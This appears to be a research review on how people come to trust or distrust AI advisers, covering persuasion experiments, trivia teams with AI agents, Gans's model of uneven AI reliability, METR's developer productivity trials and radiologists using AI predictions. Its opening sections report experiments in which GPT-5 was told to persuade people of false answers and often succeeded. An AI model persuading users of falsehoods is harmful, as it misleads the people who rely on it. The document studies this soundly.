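People in the fourth experiment tended to trust their AI adviser from the start. Of those whose adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% gave in, though they had not yet seen any record of its performance. A good record may still have increased trust a little. In an unplanned comparison, it raised the share who gave in from 74% to 90%. But the larger changes in these experiments came from people losing trust in advisers that turned out to be wrong.

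Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was a person. The human advisers were other participants, who had to argue for whichever answer the researchers gave them. In 48% of conversations, this was not the answer they had chosen themselves. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Jones and colleagues did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI. The figures therefore compare a fluent model with untrained people, and provide little evidence of whether someone would trust an AI over a doctor or an accountant.

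A good record also helped the AI much more than it helped human advisers. In the last conversation, 90% of people followed GPT-5 if it had always been right, compared with 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the shares were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be chance. One possible reason is that human advisers who had been told to defend a correct answer often explained it badly. Some invented facts to support it, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

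Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from all four experiments and found that the AI was more persuasive when arguing for true answers than for false ones only if the person was already confident. At 90% confidence, it was about 17 percentage points more likely to persuade someone of a true answer than of a false one. At 50% confidence, the difference was about 1 point. Nearly all of the advantage came from people who were confident and correct, and were therefore hard to talk out of their answer. People who are unsure and get no feedback therefore can't rely on a bad adviser failing to convince them.

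The advantage of true answers over false ones also depended on having a conversation, since true one-line hints were no more persuasive than false ones. Perhaps people need to hear an argument before they can find the flaw in it. People usually consult an AI because they are unsure, and that is when a false answer persuades them as easily as a true one. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting false answers.

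### Trivia teams that mostly got it right

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, May 2026) seems to contradict all this. In the study, 23 experienced trivia players competed in teams alongside AI agents. The players rarely relied on the AI wrongly, and they relied on it too little more often than too much.

In one part of the game, teams of up to three people agreed on an answer, saw two AI agents' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7% of the time. They switched from a correct answer to an AI's wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they started out right, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where they started out wrong.

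These percentages have different bases. They amount to roughly 10 cases of over-reliance and 30 of under-reliance out of 1,440 decisions. Gor and colleagues also describe the 3.9% as a share of "help opportunities", which would mean only the cases where an AI had the right answer. Their other figures fit the first reading better, but under-reliance was more common under either reading.

The 1.7% from the trivia games isn't comparable to the 21% to 67% in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues. In that experiment, everyone had the right answer and the AI always argued for a wrong one, so people could be misled in every case. The 1.7% is a share of all correct first answers, including the many where the AI agents were also right and nobody could have been misled. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams gave up a correct one more than 10% of the time.

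That is still well below the figures for the students, and the setting probably explains much of the gap. The players were experts who could talk to each other and were competing for points. The agents were meant to answer correctly, whereas Jones and colleagues had told their agents to persuade. The players also got feedback during the game, because they saw which agents answered the quick-fire questions and whether the answers were correct.

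Although the overall rate of under-reliance was low, teams failed to switch 64.5% of the time when one agent backed their wrong answer and another offered the correct one. Gor and colleagues count this as under-reliance, but these teams also relied too much on the agent that agreed with them.

In the quick-fire part of the game, over-reliance was the more common mistake. An agent could answer for the team without asking, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Players could mute an agent for the rest of the game. Compared with the best possible timing, 73% of mutes came too late and 18% too early. The early ones were further off, by almost ten questions on average. Some delay is unavoidable, because the best timing requires knowing in advance which questions an agent will get wrong. Eight of the nine teams still scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on.

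Teams also got better at choosing between the two agents. When the agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the correct one 27% of the time early on and 75% by the end. They could still learn about a muted agent because they saw its suggestions in the other part of the game. Someone who stops using an AI altogether gets no such evidence, so a belief that it is useless can last indefinitely in a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

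### What feedback has to supply

Seeing more of an AI's answers is not enough to correct a belief about it. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, seeing five answers without feedback did not change what people did. The researchers point out that people often get no feedback in ordinary life. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. An employer may reject a job application for reasons unrelated to the letter an AI wrote, and nobody will ever settle some questions about history or politics.

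The feedback also has to be separate for each kind of task. Otherwise people will apply what they learned from one task to another, as they did between grammar and travel planning, or settle on an average like the office manager's 70%. Adding up the results may also help. Most single results did not change people's estimates, so Biswas and colleagues propose testing running totals. Gor and colleagues similarly suggest telling users that the AI has helped on, say, eight of the last ten science questions. Neither group has tested whether such totals correct beliefs faster.

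If an organisation doesn't otherwise find out whether an agent's outputs were right, it could audit the agent by paying an expert to check some of them. Alternatively, it could mix in tasks whose answers it already knows, provided they resemble the real ones.

A small audit is enough to detect large differences. Suppose the office manager has an expert check ten spreadsheets and ten leaflets. If the agent gets 95% of spreadsheets right, it will get at least nine of the ten right in about 91% of audits. If it gets 45% of leaflets right, it will do that well in only about one audit in 200. She would almost certainly discover that the agent is much worse at leaflets. Small differences take many more checks to detect. If her reliance threshold is 90% and the agent's true rate is 92%, she would need around 700 checks to be reasonably sure which side of the threshold it is on. But she has little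 to gain from finding out, because with the values used earlier, where a failure loses 300, she would lose only 8 each time she wrongly kept the task.

The expert should choose the outputs at random. If staff send only the answers they doubt, the audit will miss the wrong answers that convinced them, and Jones and colleagues found that people who know little about a question are easily convinced. The expert should also work out the answer before reading the agent's, as the trivia teams did, because the agent's argument could sway the expert too.

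Finally, an audit describes the agent as it was at the time. People who had seen an adviser get four answers right were more likely to believe it when it began to argue for false answers. An organisation could make the same mistake by relying on a good audit after the developer has changed the model, so it would need to repeat the checks after each change.

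## A model of an AI whose reliability varies from task to task

The office manager could audit her agent with ten spreadsheets and ten leaflets because she knew which two kinds of task to compare. But users often don't know which tasks are of the same kind. In January 2026, the economist Joshua Gans modelled this situation in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. The users in his model know how good an AI is on average, but not how good it is at their specific task.

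### Known points and the gaps between them

Gans places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task is a number. For example, the tasks might be to estimate the temperature at different points along a road. Two nearby points usually have similar temperatures, and the further apart they are, the less we can infer about one from the other. Gans represents this with Brownian motion, a random path on which the difference between two answers averages zero and has a variance equal to the distance between the tasks.

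The AI has the correct answer at randomly placed points, like weather stations along the road. There are on average λ (lambda) points per unit of length, so the average gap between neighbouring points is 1/λ. For every other task, the AI estimates the answer by drawing a straight line between the known answers on either side. If two stations 8 km apart record 10 and 14 degrees, it estimates 11 degrees 2 km from the first.

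No better estimate is possible from the known points, but it can still be wrong. In a gap of length *X*, at distance *d* from one end, the variance of the error is

*d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*.

This is 2 × 6/8, or 1.5, at 2 km along the 8 km gap, and it reaches 2 in the middle. In a 2 km gap it never exceeds 0.5. The average over a whole gap is *X*/6, so tasks in long gaps have larger errors on average. A better AI has a higher λ and therefore shorter gaps.

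### Why users spend most of their time in long gaps

To show how an average can mislead, Gans describes a bridge with spans that alternate between 2 and 8 metres. Long spans sag more and are more dangerous. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge walks 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. If they consider an average of up to 6 metres safe and rely on the engineer's figure, they will cross a bridge they should avoid.

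Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. The effect is even larger with randomly placed points. The next known point to the right of a random task is 1/λ away on average, because random points are no more likely to be near one starting place than another. The same is true to the left, so the gap around a random task averages 2/λ, twice the average across all gaps.

The formula for gap lengths gives the same result. The probability density of a gap of length *x* is λe<sup>−λ*x*</sup>, and the chance that a task falls in a gap is proportional to the gap's length. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives λ²*x*e<sup>−λ*x*</sup>, which has a mean of 2/λ. For any pattern of gaps, the average gap around a random task is the ordinary average times 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. For the bridge, CV is 3/5, so the average gap around a random task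 is 5 × 1.36 = 6.8, as before.

Since the average error variance in a gap is a sixth of the gap's length, a random task has an expected error variance of 1/(3λ). A user who averages over gaps would expect half as much, 1/(6λ). People could make this mistake by relying on a benchmark that has one question for each area of knowledge, however large the area. Testing the AI on a random sample of their own tasks would avoid it.

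The factor of two also depends on which tasks a user has. In a related paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans concludes that an organisation's losses exceed those on a benchmark exactly when the tasks it uses the AI for most are the ones the AI handles worst. If a company mainly needs something the AI does well, the benchmark could understate how well the AI works for that company.

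Improving the AI everywhere does not remove the paradox. With twice as many supports, the spans are 1 and 4 metres, and the walker still spends 80% of the way on the long ones. Adding supports only to the long spans is more effective. One more support per 10 metres reduces the walker's average from 6.8 to 3.6 metres if it goes in the middle of each long span, but only to 6.6 if it goes in the middle of each short one. The engineer's average falls to 3.3 metres in both cases, so a developer who wants a higher score on that kind of benchmark has no reason to prefer the more useful improvement.

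### What it is worth to know where an AI is reliable

In Gans's model, a perfect answer is worth 1 more than the alternative, such as doing the task oneself. Relative to that alternative, using the AI is worth 1 − (error variance)/*q*, where *q* is the error variance at which the two are equally good. High-stakes tasks have a low *q*.

Someone who can't tell where the AI is reliable has to use it for everything or nothing. Using it for everything pays if the expected error variance is no more than *q*, which means

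*q* ≥ 1/(3λ).

Gans defines a reliability ratio, *R* = 3λ*q*, which is the error a user can tolerate divided by the error they should expect. In the model, the user should adopt the AI if *R* is at least 1.

A user who knows how reliable the AI is on every task can instead use it only for tasks where the error variance is below *q*. The table, calculated from Gans's formulas, compares the two users. All values are averages per task, including tasks the user does without the AI.

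| Reliability ratio *R* | Value of using the AI for everything | Value of using it only where it is reliable | Share of tasks handed over with a map | Gain from the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 | 35% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 61% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 88% | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 99% | Less than 0.01 |

When *R* is 0.5, a user without a map is right to refuse the AI, because using it for every task would be much worse than not using it. Yet the AI is better than the alternative for about a third of tasks. Although the user has no wrong belief about the average, they lose 0.18 per task because they don't know which tasks those are.

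The map and a better AI each make the other more valuable as long as the AI isn't good enough to use blindly. Improving the AI from 0.5 to 1 is worth 0.16 to a user with a map but nothing to a user without a map, who gains nothing from adopting the AI even at 1. Above 1, each makes the other less valuable. Improving the AI from 1 to 2 is worth 0.50 to the user without a map but only 0.22 to the user with one, who was already avoiding the worst tasks.

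Knowing how reliable the AI is on each task is most valuable when the AI is just good enough to use for everything. If a perfect answer is worth $10 more than the alternative, a user should pay up to about $3.40 per task for this knowledge when *R* is 1, but only about 50 cents when *R* is 2. An organisation that requires staff to check every output should therefore reconsider the rule as the AI improves.

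### The abstention trap

Real users have to learn from experience which tasks an agent does reliably, but they may try it only on tasks they already consider safe. Gans calls the result an abstention trap. Suppose the office manager gives her agent only spreadsheets, and an update then raises its success rate on leaflets from 45% to 95%. Her spreadsheets turn out just as before, so she has no reason to change her mind about leaflets. When a failure loses 300, as in the earlier example, she gives up 20 on every leaflet she still makes herself.

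Gans proves that an improvement has no effect on users' choices until they try a task close enough to it to learn from the result, so users who never try such a task never benefit. His proof assumes that users learn nothing about tasks beyond a certain distance from those they have tried. That assumption is almost the opposite of the error that Dreyfuss and Raux studied, in which an employer draws conclusions about every task from a single one. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, never using AI is always an equilibrium, and it is the extreme case of the trap.

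Caution makes the trap worse. Suppose a user can tolerate an error variance of 1 and estimates that the AI's error variance on some task is 0.8, give or take 0.3. Going by their best guess, they should use the AI, but if they add 0.3 to be safe, they get 1.1 and decide not to. Because they don't use it, they see no results that could reduce their uncertainty.

Improvements are easier to discover in tasks similar to those people already give an agent. If the manager's agent becomes surprisingly good at charts in spreadsheets, she may let it make a leaflet that is mostly charts, and then a more difficult one. A developer could also publish convincing evidence of what has improved, so that users don't have to discover the improvements by accident.

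### Why reasonable people stop trying

Economists have long known that learning by trial can end too early. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a shop that doesn't know how well a product will sell at different prices. The title refers to a slot machine with two levers whose payouts the player has to learn by pulling them. Rothschild showed that even a shop that plans perfectly may never find out which price is best.

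*Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) explains the simplest case, in which one lever always pays the same known amount. If a player's choice depends only on their current beliefs, they will never return to the uncertain lever once they switch to the known one. They learn nothing new from the known lever, so their beliefs and choice stay the same. For the office manager, the known lever is doing the work herself.

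Rothschild's seller stops experimenting because the cost of another trial comes now and the benefit of the information comes later. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) notes that this kind of incomplete learning depends on valuing future rewards less than present ones. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) proves that in such problems, as an optimal learner becomes more patient, their average payoff approaches what they would get with full information. These results are reassuring only if the options stay the same. When a new version of an agent appears every few months, even a patient user has little time to benefit from what they learned about the old one.

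Bad early experiences also have a lasting effect on people who don't plan so carefully. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids even cold ones. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) showed that repeating whatever has worked creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are. This bias particularly affects new and risky options, as AI agents often are.

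The bias appears even if people only cut back on an option instead of abandoning it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which an option's results average zero with a standard deviation of 1. Learners try it twice, then ten more times if those two results average above zero, or once more if they don't. The learners' final averages have a mean of −0.14, and 59% of learners underestimate the option.

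This happens because later results dilute a good start more than a bad one. A learner whose first two results average +1 will, after ten more, have an expected average of 2/12, or about 0.17. A learner whose first two results average −1 and who tries once more will have an expected average of −2/3. Denrell also shows that Bayesian updating removes the bias on average across learners, but most learners' estimates can still end up below the mean of their prior.

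For AI, this means experience tends to correct overtrust more than undertrust, because people who trust an agent too much keep using it and see it fail. The correction happens only if they get feedback.

### What a deliberate test costs

Users can escape the trap by occasionally trying the agent on tasks they wouldn't normally give it. Suppose that after an update, the office manager thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the agent now gets 95% of leaflets right, and a three-in-four chance that it still gets 45% right. Simply using its next leaflet would lose her 180 on average if the agent hadn't improved and gain her only 20 if it had. She would do better to make ten leaflets herself, have the agent make the same ten, and compare the results.

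If the comparison takes extra time worth 10 per leaflet, the ten-leaflet test costs 100. At ten leaflets a month, an improved agent would save her 200 a month. If she expects to use this version for another eleven months, the test has an expected benefit of about 550, ignoring the small chance that ten leaflets mislead her. If a new version will replace it after one month, the expected benefit is only 50, less than the test costs, so she should skip it even though her belief about the agent may be wrong.

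Mapping all of an agent's abilities this way would take far longer. Gans gives an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains when users always test the task they are least sure about. In one standard case where reliability varies sharply between similar tasks, the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to *t*<sup>−1/(*n* + 1)</sup>, where *t* is the number of tests and *n* is the number of ways in which tasks differ. Halving the limit takes four times as many tests if tasks differ in one way, and sixteen times as many if they differ in three. People can therefore learn to use an agent well for a narrow, repetitive job much faster than for open-ended work.

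People can also learn from each other's tests. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) ran a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. They told some of the firms how others had reorganised their work around AI. This prompted those firms to look for uses in more parts of the business, and they found 44% more uses than the rest. The result suggests that firms often overlook uses they could find, although the count doesn't show how much each use was worth.

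However, missing information may explain only part of people's slowness to return to an option that has improved. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, people made repeated choices between options, one of which got better or worse over time. Some saw only their own results, while others also saw what the option they hadn't chosen would have paid. In the second part of the task, those who saw only their own results made the best choice 44% of the time when an option had improved and 67% when one had got worse. Among those who saw both results, the figures were 52% and 64%.

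Giving an agent more chances is not always wise either. Denrell and March found that people who change their behaviour more slowly are less likely to reject good options early, but they also keep using bad ones for longer. A small test with a fixed number of tasks limits how long people use a bad agent.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Real tasks differ in more than one way, so Gans replaces the gaps on a line with cells in several dimensions, each containing the tasks that are closer to one known point than to any other. A random task is still more likely to fall in a large cell, but the effect weakens as dimensions are added. An approximate formula in *On the size-distribution of Poisson Voronoi cells*, by Járai-Szabó and Néda, implies that the cell around a random task is about 1.5 times the average size on a line, 1.29 times on a plane and 1.2 times in three dimensions. These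 figures suggest that the factor of two may be much too high for realistic tasks, although cells aren't the same as gaps and their size doesn't translate directly into error. Mapping realistic tasks still takes longer.

The rule for blind adoption also assumes that losses grow in proportion to the error variance. If large errors are disproportionately harmful, a good average isn't enough. On a bridge with nine 1-metre spans for every 8-metre span, the average span length, weighted by distance walked, is 4.3 metres. That is better than on a bridge made entirely of 5-metre spans, but almost half the walk is on 8-metre spans, so someone who fears those most may prefer the regular bridge. Likewise, a hospital and a marketing agency could reasonably choose different AI models, depending on how much large errors harm them.

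The AI in Gans's model also makes the best possible use of the information from its training. A real AI may answer badly even where its training gave it enough information, which would make its errors larger than in the model. However, many current AI systems can spend extra time reasoning about a task. Gans treats this reasoning as a second, imperfect estimate of the answer. If the second estimate has an error variance of 1, combining it with the first reduces an error variance of 4 to 0.8, but an error variance of 0.25 only to 0.2. Reasoning therefore makes the AI's performance less uneven, and users who know which tasks it is weak at can pay for reasoning only on those.

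The abstention trap depends on another favourable assumption, that updates never make the AI worse at anything. If they sometimes do, people have a better reason to be cautious after an update and more reason to test, because tasks that used to be safe may no longer be.

The least realistic assumption is probably that users know nothing about how reliable the AI is on a particular task. The Irish Times' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (2026) quotes Gans as saying that problems "can come from anywhere". But the same article explains that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, works well in mathematics and programming, where it is clear whether an answer is right, and less well in creative writing. A user who knows this can roughly predict in which areas the AI will be more reliable, but not which tasks it will fail at within each area.

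The AI may also give clues about its reliability. In *Delegation and Oversight* (2026), a model of how companies design AI products, the AI assesses its reliability on a task and then indicates whether it is willing to continue. Gans also allows for such signals. The more accurate they are, the closer a user without a map of the AI's reliability comes to the results of a user who has one.

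## Software developers who misjudged how much AI helped them

Software developers can usually tell whether an AI's code works, because they can run it and colleagues often review it, but it is much harder to tell whether the AI saved them time, because they never see how long the same task would have taken without it. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in which developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

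### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on their usual open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average.

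| | Effect of AI on completion time | What this means for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Measured effect | +19% | 119 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |

Weeks of experience had barely changed the developers' belief. The trial paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to hurry whether or not they used AI.

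The developers didn't have to use AI, so any who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. Becker and colleagues therefore think over-optimism contributed to the slowdown by leading developers to use AI when they would have been faster without it. Such over-reliance can waste a lot of time. A 19% slowdown adds nearly six hours to tasks that would take 30 hours a week without AI.

The developers misjudged how long their tasks would have taken without AI, but they weren't bad at judging time in general. Their forecasts predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, and the times they reported matched their screen recordings. On tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' reports and 25% by the recordings.

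### The missing comparison

One participant expected to solve a performance problem in 30 minutes and spent more than four hours on it with AI. Perhaps the AI wasted most of that time, or perhaps the problem was harder than it looked and would have taken even longer without AI. The participant couldn't tell which, because they had solved the problem only once.

A developer in this position has to guess, and the most noticeable difference may be how much less code they typed. Suppose a task divides up like this, in minutes:

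| Activity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching | 30 | 30 |
| Writing code | 50 | 20 |
| Testing | 20 | 20 |
| Writing prompts | 0 | 14 |
| Waiting for the AI | 0 | 6 |
| Reviewing and correcting its code | 0 | 29 |
| Total | 100 | 119 |

The developer spends 119 minutes on a task and notices that AI saved 30 minutes of typing. If they add the two, they conclude that the task would have taken 149 minutes without AI and that AI cut the time by 20%. But the 119 minutes include 49 minutes of prompting, waiting and reviewing that they would not have needed without AI, so the task would have taken 100 minutes.

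These numbers are made up to match the trial's averages, and the trial didn't test whether developers reason this way. The actual lost time was also spread across more activities. In the recordings, developers who could use AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time on prompts and were idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on an attempt with AI, then undid all of it.

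Recording task times would give developers only limited help in judging how AI affects their speed. Each developer in the trial completed about fifteen tasks. Judging by the precision of the whole trial, that is too few for one developer to rule out either that AI cut their time by a third or that it doubled it. Records from ordinary work are even less informative, because people choose AI for the tasks where they expect it to help, so the tasks they do without it are of a different kind.

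AI can eventually produce good code and still take more time than it saves. Developers can't detect this by checking whether the code is correct, so seeing an agent fail, which can correct overtrust in other cases, doesn't help here. A developer who uses AI for everything is in the opposite of Gans's abstention trap, because they see plenty of results from the AI but none from working without it.

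### The follow-up, and the people who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when many developers had already started using coding agents that worked more independently, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The experiment included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) describes the results.

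| Group | Effect of AI on completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero. METR (2026) also considers the data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

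Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes alone. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20% overall. If the developer withholds three of those four from the experiment, the measured saving across the remaining seven tasks is only 7%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low.

The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people refuse to take part. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

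METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this partly on conversations with participants, and considers the data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

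### Could developers tell which tasks AI would speed up?

The argument that METR's estimates are too low depends on developers having withheld tasks on which AI would have saved more time. If the savings they expected were unrelated to the actual savings, withholding tasks would not bias the estimates downward.

The first trial suggests that developers could roughly tell where AI would help most, even though they misjudged how much it would help overall. On tasks where they had forecast a time saving of at least a third, AI did not slow them down, and the less time they had expected to save, the more it slowed them down. The people who predicted ChatGPT's answers to school mathematics made the opposite mistake, since they judged its average performance correctly but not which problems it would solve.

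An independent reanalysis of the follow-up data provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. It found an overall speedup of 6%, with 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. The evidence is weak because the analyst chose the one-hour cutoff partly for the larger difference it produced, and did not calculate how much of that difference could be due to chance. The analyst also made a deliberately generous guess of about a 20% speedup, which assumed that half of the data was missing and that the missing tasks and developers resembled those with the largest gains.

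If developers can rank tasks by how much AI will help, they can reduce the harm from over-optimism without knowing exactly how over-optimistic they are. In the first trial, a developer who used AI only when they expected it to cut a task's time by at least a third would probably have avoided most of the slowdown. But the trial was too small to give precise results for groups of tasks, and the right cutoff would be different for newer tools.

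### How far the trial can be trusted

The 19% slowdown shouldn't be applied to developers in general, because the sample was only sixteen developers and they were unusual. They knew their projects so well that AI could add little to their knowledge, and it slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Developers who relied heavily on AI may also have been less willing to join. The participants' misjudgment is harder to dismiss. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the bottom of the confidence interval, they were still wrong by more than 20 percentage points.

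People don't always overestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which developers finished a short, self-contained task 56% faster but put their gain at about 35%. Unlike the developers in METR's study, they did not mistake a slowdown for a speedup. Their estimate may even have been about right, because the measured gain was imprecise, with an interval from 21% to 89%.

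Lack of practice with the tools is a less convincing explanation. Only 44% of METR's developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the others. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI also made little difference. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did seem to be about 25% faster with AI. But after the paper appeared, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. Adding this developer's tasks reduced the speedup for the most experienced group to roughly zero.

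Developers may also have been getting benefits other than speed. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, and one said that working with AI felt like less effort. In Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, a commentator wondered whether making coders feel good might be worth the lost productivity. Engineers can be satisfied with a tool that saves them little time. According to *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% of engineers in a survey were satisfied with Copilot, although about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week.

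A developer who knows that AI adds 19 minutes to a 100-minute task may still sensibly use it because the work is more pleasant, though an employer who pays for those 19 minutes might decide differently. But the developers METR studied thought AI made their work more pleasant and saved them time, so they had never had to decide whether the pleasure was worth the extra time.

### Perceived and actual gains in 2026

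*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar error on much simpler tasks, such as adding numbers or correcting spelling. The researchers asked 600 US adults to predict how long the tasks would take, then had 1,001 people do them either alone or with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The first group expected the chatbot to save 56 seconds per task, but the measured saving was 7.5 seconds, which is small enough to be due to chance.

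These people estimated almost correctly how long they would take without the chatbot. With it, they expected to take 43 seconds but took 86 on average. Just writing the prompt took 49 seconds, so they would have taken longer than expected even if the chatbot had replied instantly. The chatbot made the work feel easier, but by less than they had predicted.

Using the chatbot made the error worse. In another experiment, people first had to do two tasks either with the chatbot or alone. Those who had used it then chose it for 45% of later tasks, compared with 28% for those who had worked alone, although the tasks were easy and it saved no time on average. They were also less likely to say that working alone was faster. The experiment took only a few minutes, so it can't show whether the error would last.

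Professional developers now report large gains from AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly in early 2026, and the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

Both kinds of answer can be correct, as an example in METR (2026) shows. An engineer used to spend an eight-hour day writing four documents and making four changes to a program. AI then halves the time each change takes, so the engineer makes eight a day and still writes four documents. The old day's work now takes six hours, a speedup of 33%, but the new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a speedup of 50%. The gain in value normally lies between the two, because the engineer chose to make the extra changes only once they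 took less time. People who base their estimate on their current tasks will therefore tend to give a figure higher than the gain in value, even if they correctly judge how long each task takes with and without AI.

Some of the claims in the survey were probably also wrong. METR examined seven people who said on at least two measures that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR tentatively suggests that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial. If so, reading about the trial may have done more to correct their beliefs than using AI every day. But they may have overreacted to the trial, or AI may help less with the kind of work they do.

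Other developers may be revising their estimates too. In a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year (InfoQ, *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell*, 2026). They may have become more realistic, but that is hard to know without measurements of the time they actually saved. In May 2026, METR knew of only one study that had compared developers' beliefs with a field experiment on the same developers, its own 2025 trial.

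Even a developer who measured their own time accurately could overestimate how much AI helped their team. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records of software work at 718 companies and found that AI agents made coding more productive, but the companies' software output rose by less. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision. The developer who used AI may have finished sooner, while a colleague's extra time checking the code offset part of the saving.

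## Radiologists who receive AI predictions

The developers in METR's trial could decide for each task whether to use AI. Radiologists who see an AI's prediction next to an X-ray also have to decide how much to let it change their own opinion. In a large experiment, radiologists took the AI's predictions into account. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average.

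### The experiment

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various findings and recommended whether to treat or follow up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

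The AI, CheXpert, is an image classifier trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It only gives a probability for each finding, so it is much simpler than an agent. The researchers randomly varied whether radiologists saw these probabilities and whether they saw the patient's history, meaning the doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had no access to the history, which can change a diagnosis. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely.

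Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients, 15 in each of four conditions (with or without the AI, and with or without the patient's history). Another 33, in Vietnam, read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. The last 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. Because the last two groups read the same patients with and without the AI, their readings show how it changed a radiologist's view of a given patient.

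Most chest findings have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors often order it only if the radiologist recommends it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore judged accuracy by the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The lack of tests also means radiologists often get no feedback in their ordinary work.

### Why accuracy did not rise

The AI gave a patient with a finding a higher probability of having it than a patient without it 85% of the time, outperforming 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own estimate reached 88%, so each contained information the other lacked.

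When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average distance from the specialists' verdict stayed at about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving them the patient's history reduced that distance by 4%. Paying some participants for accuracy made no clear difference.

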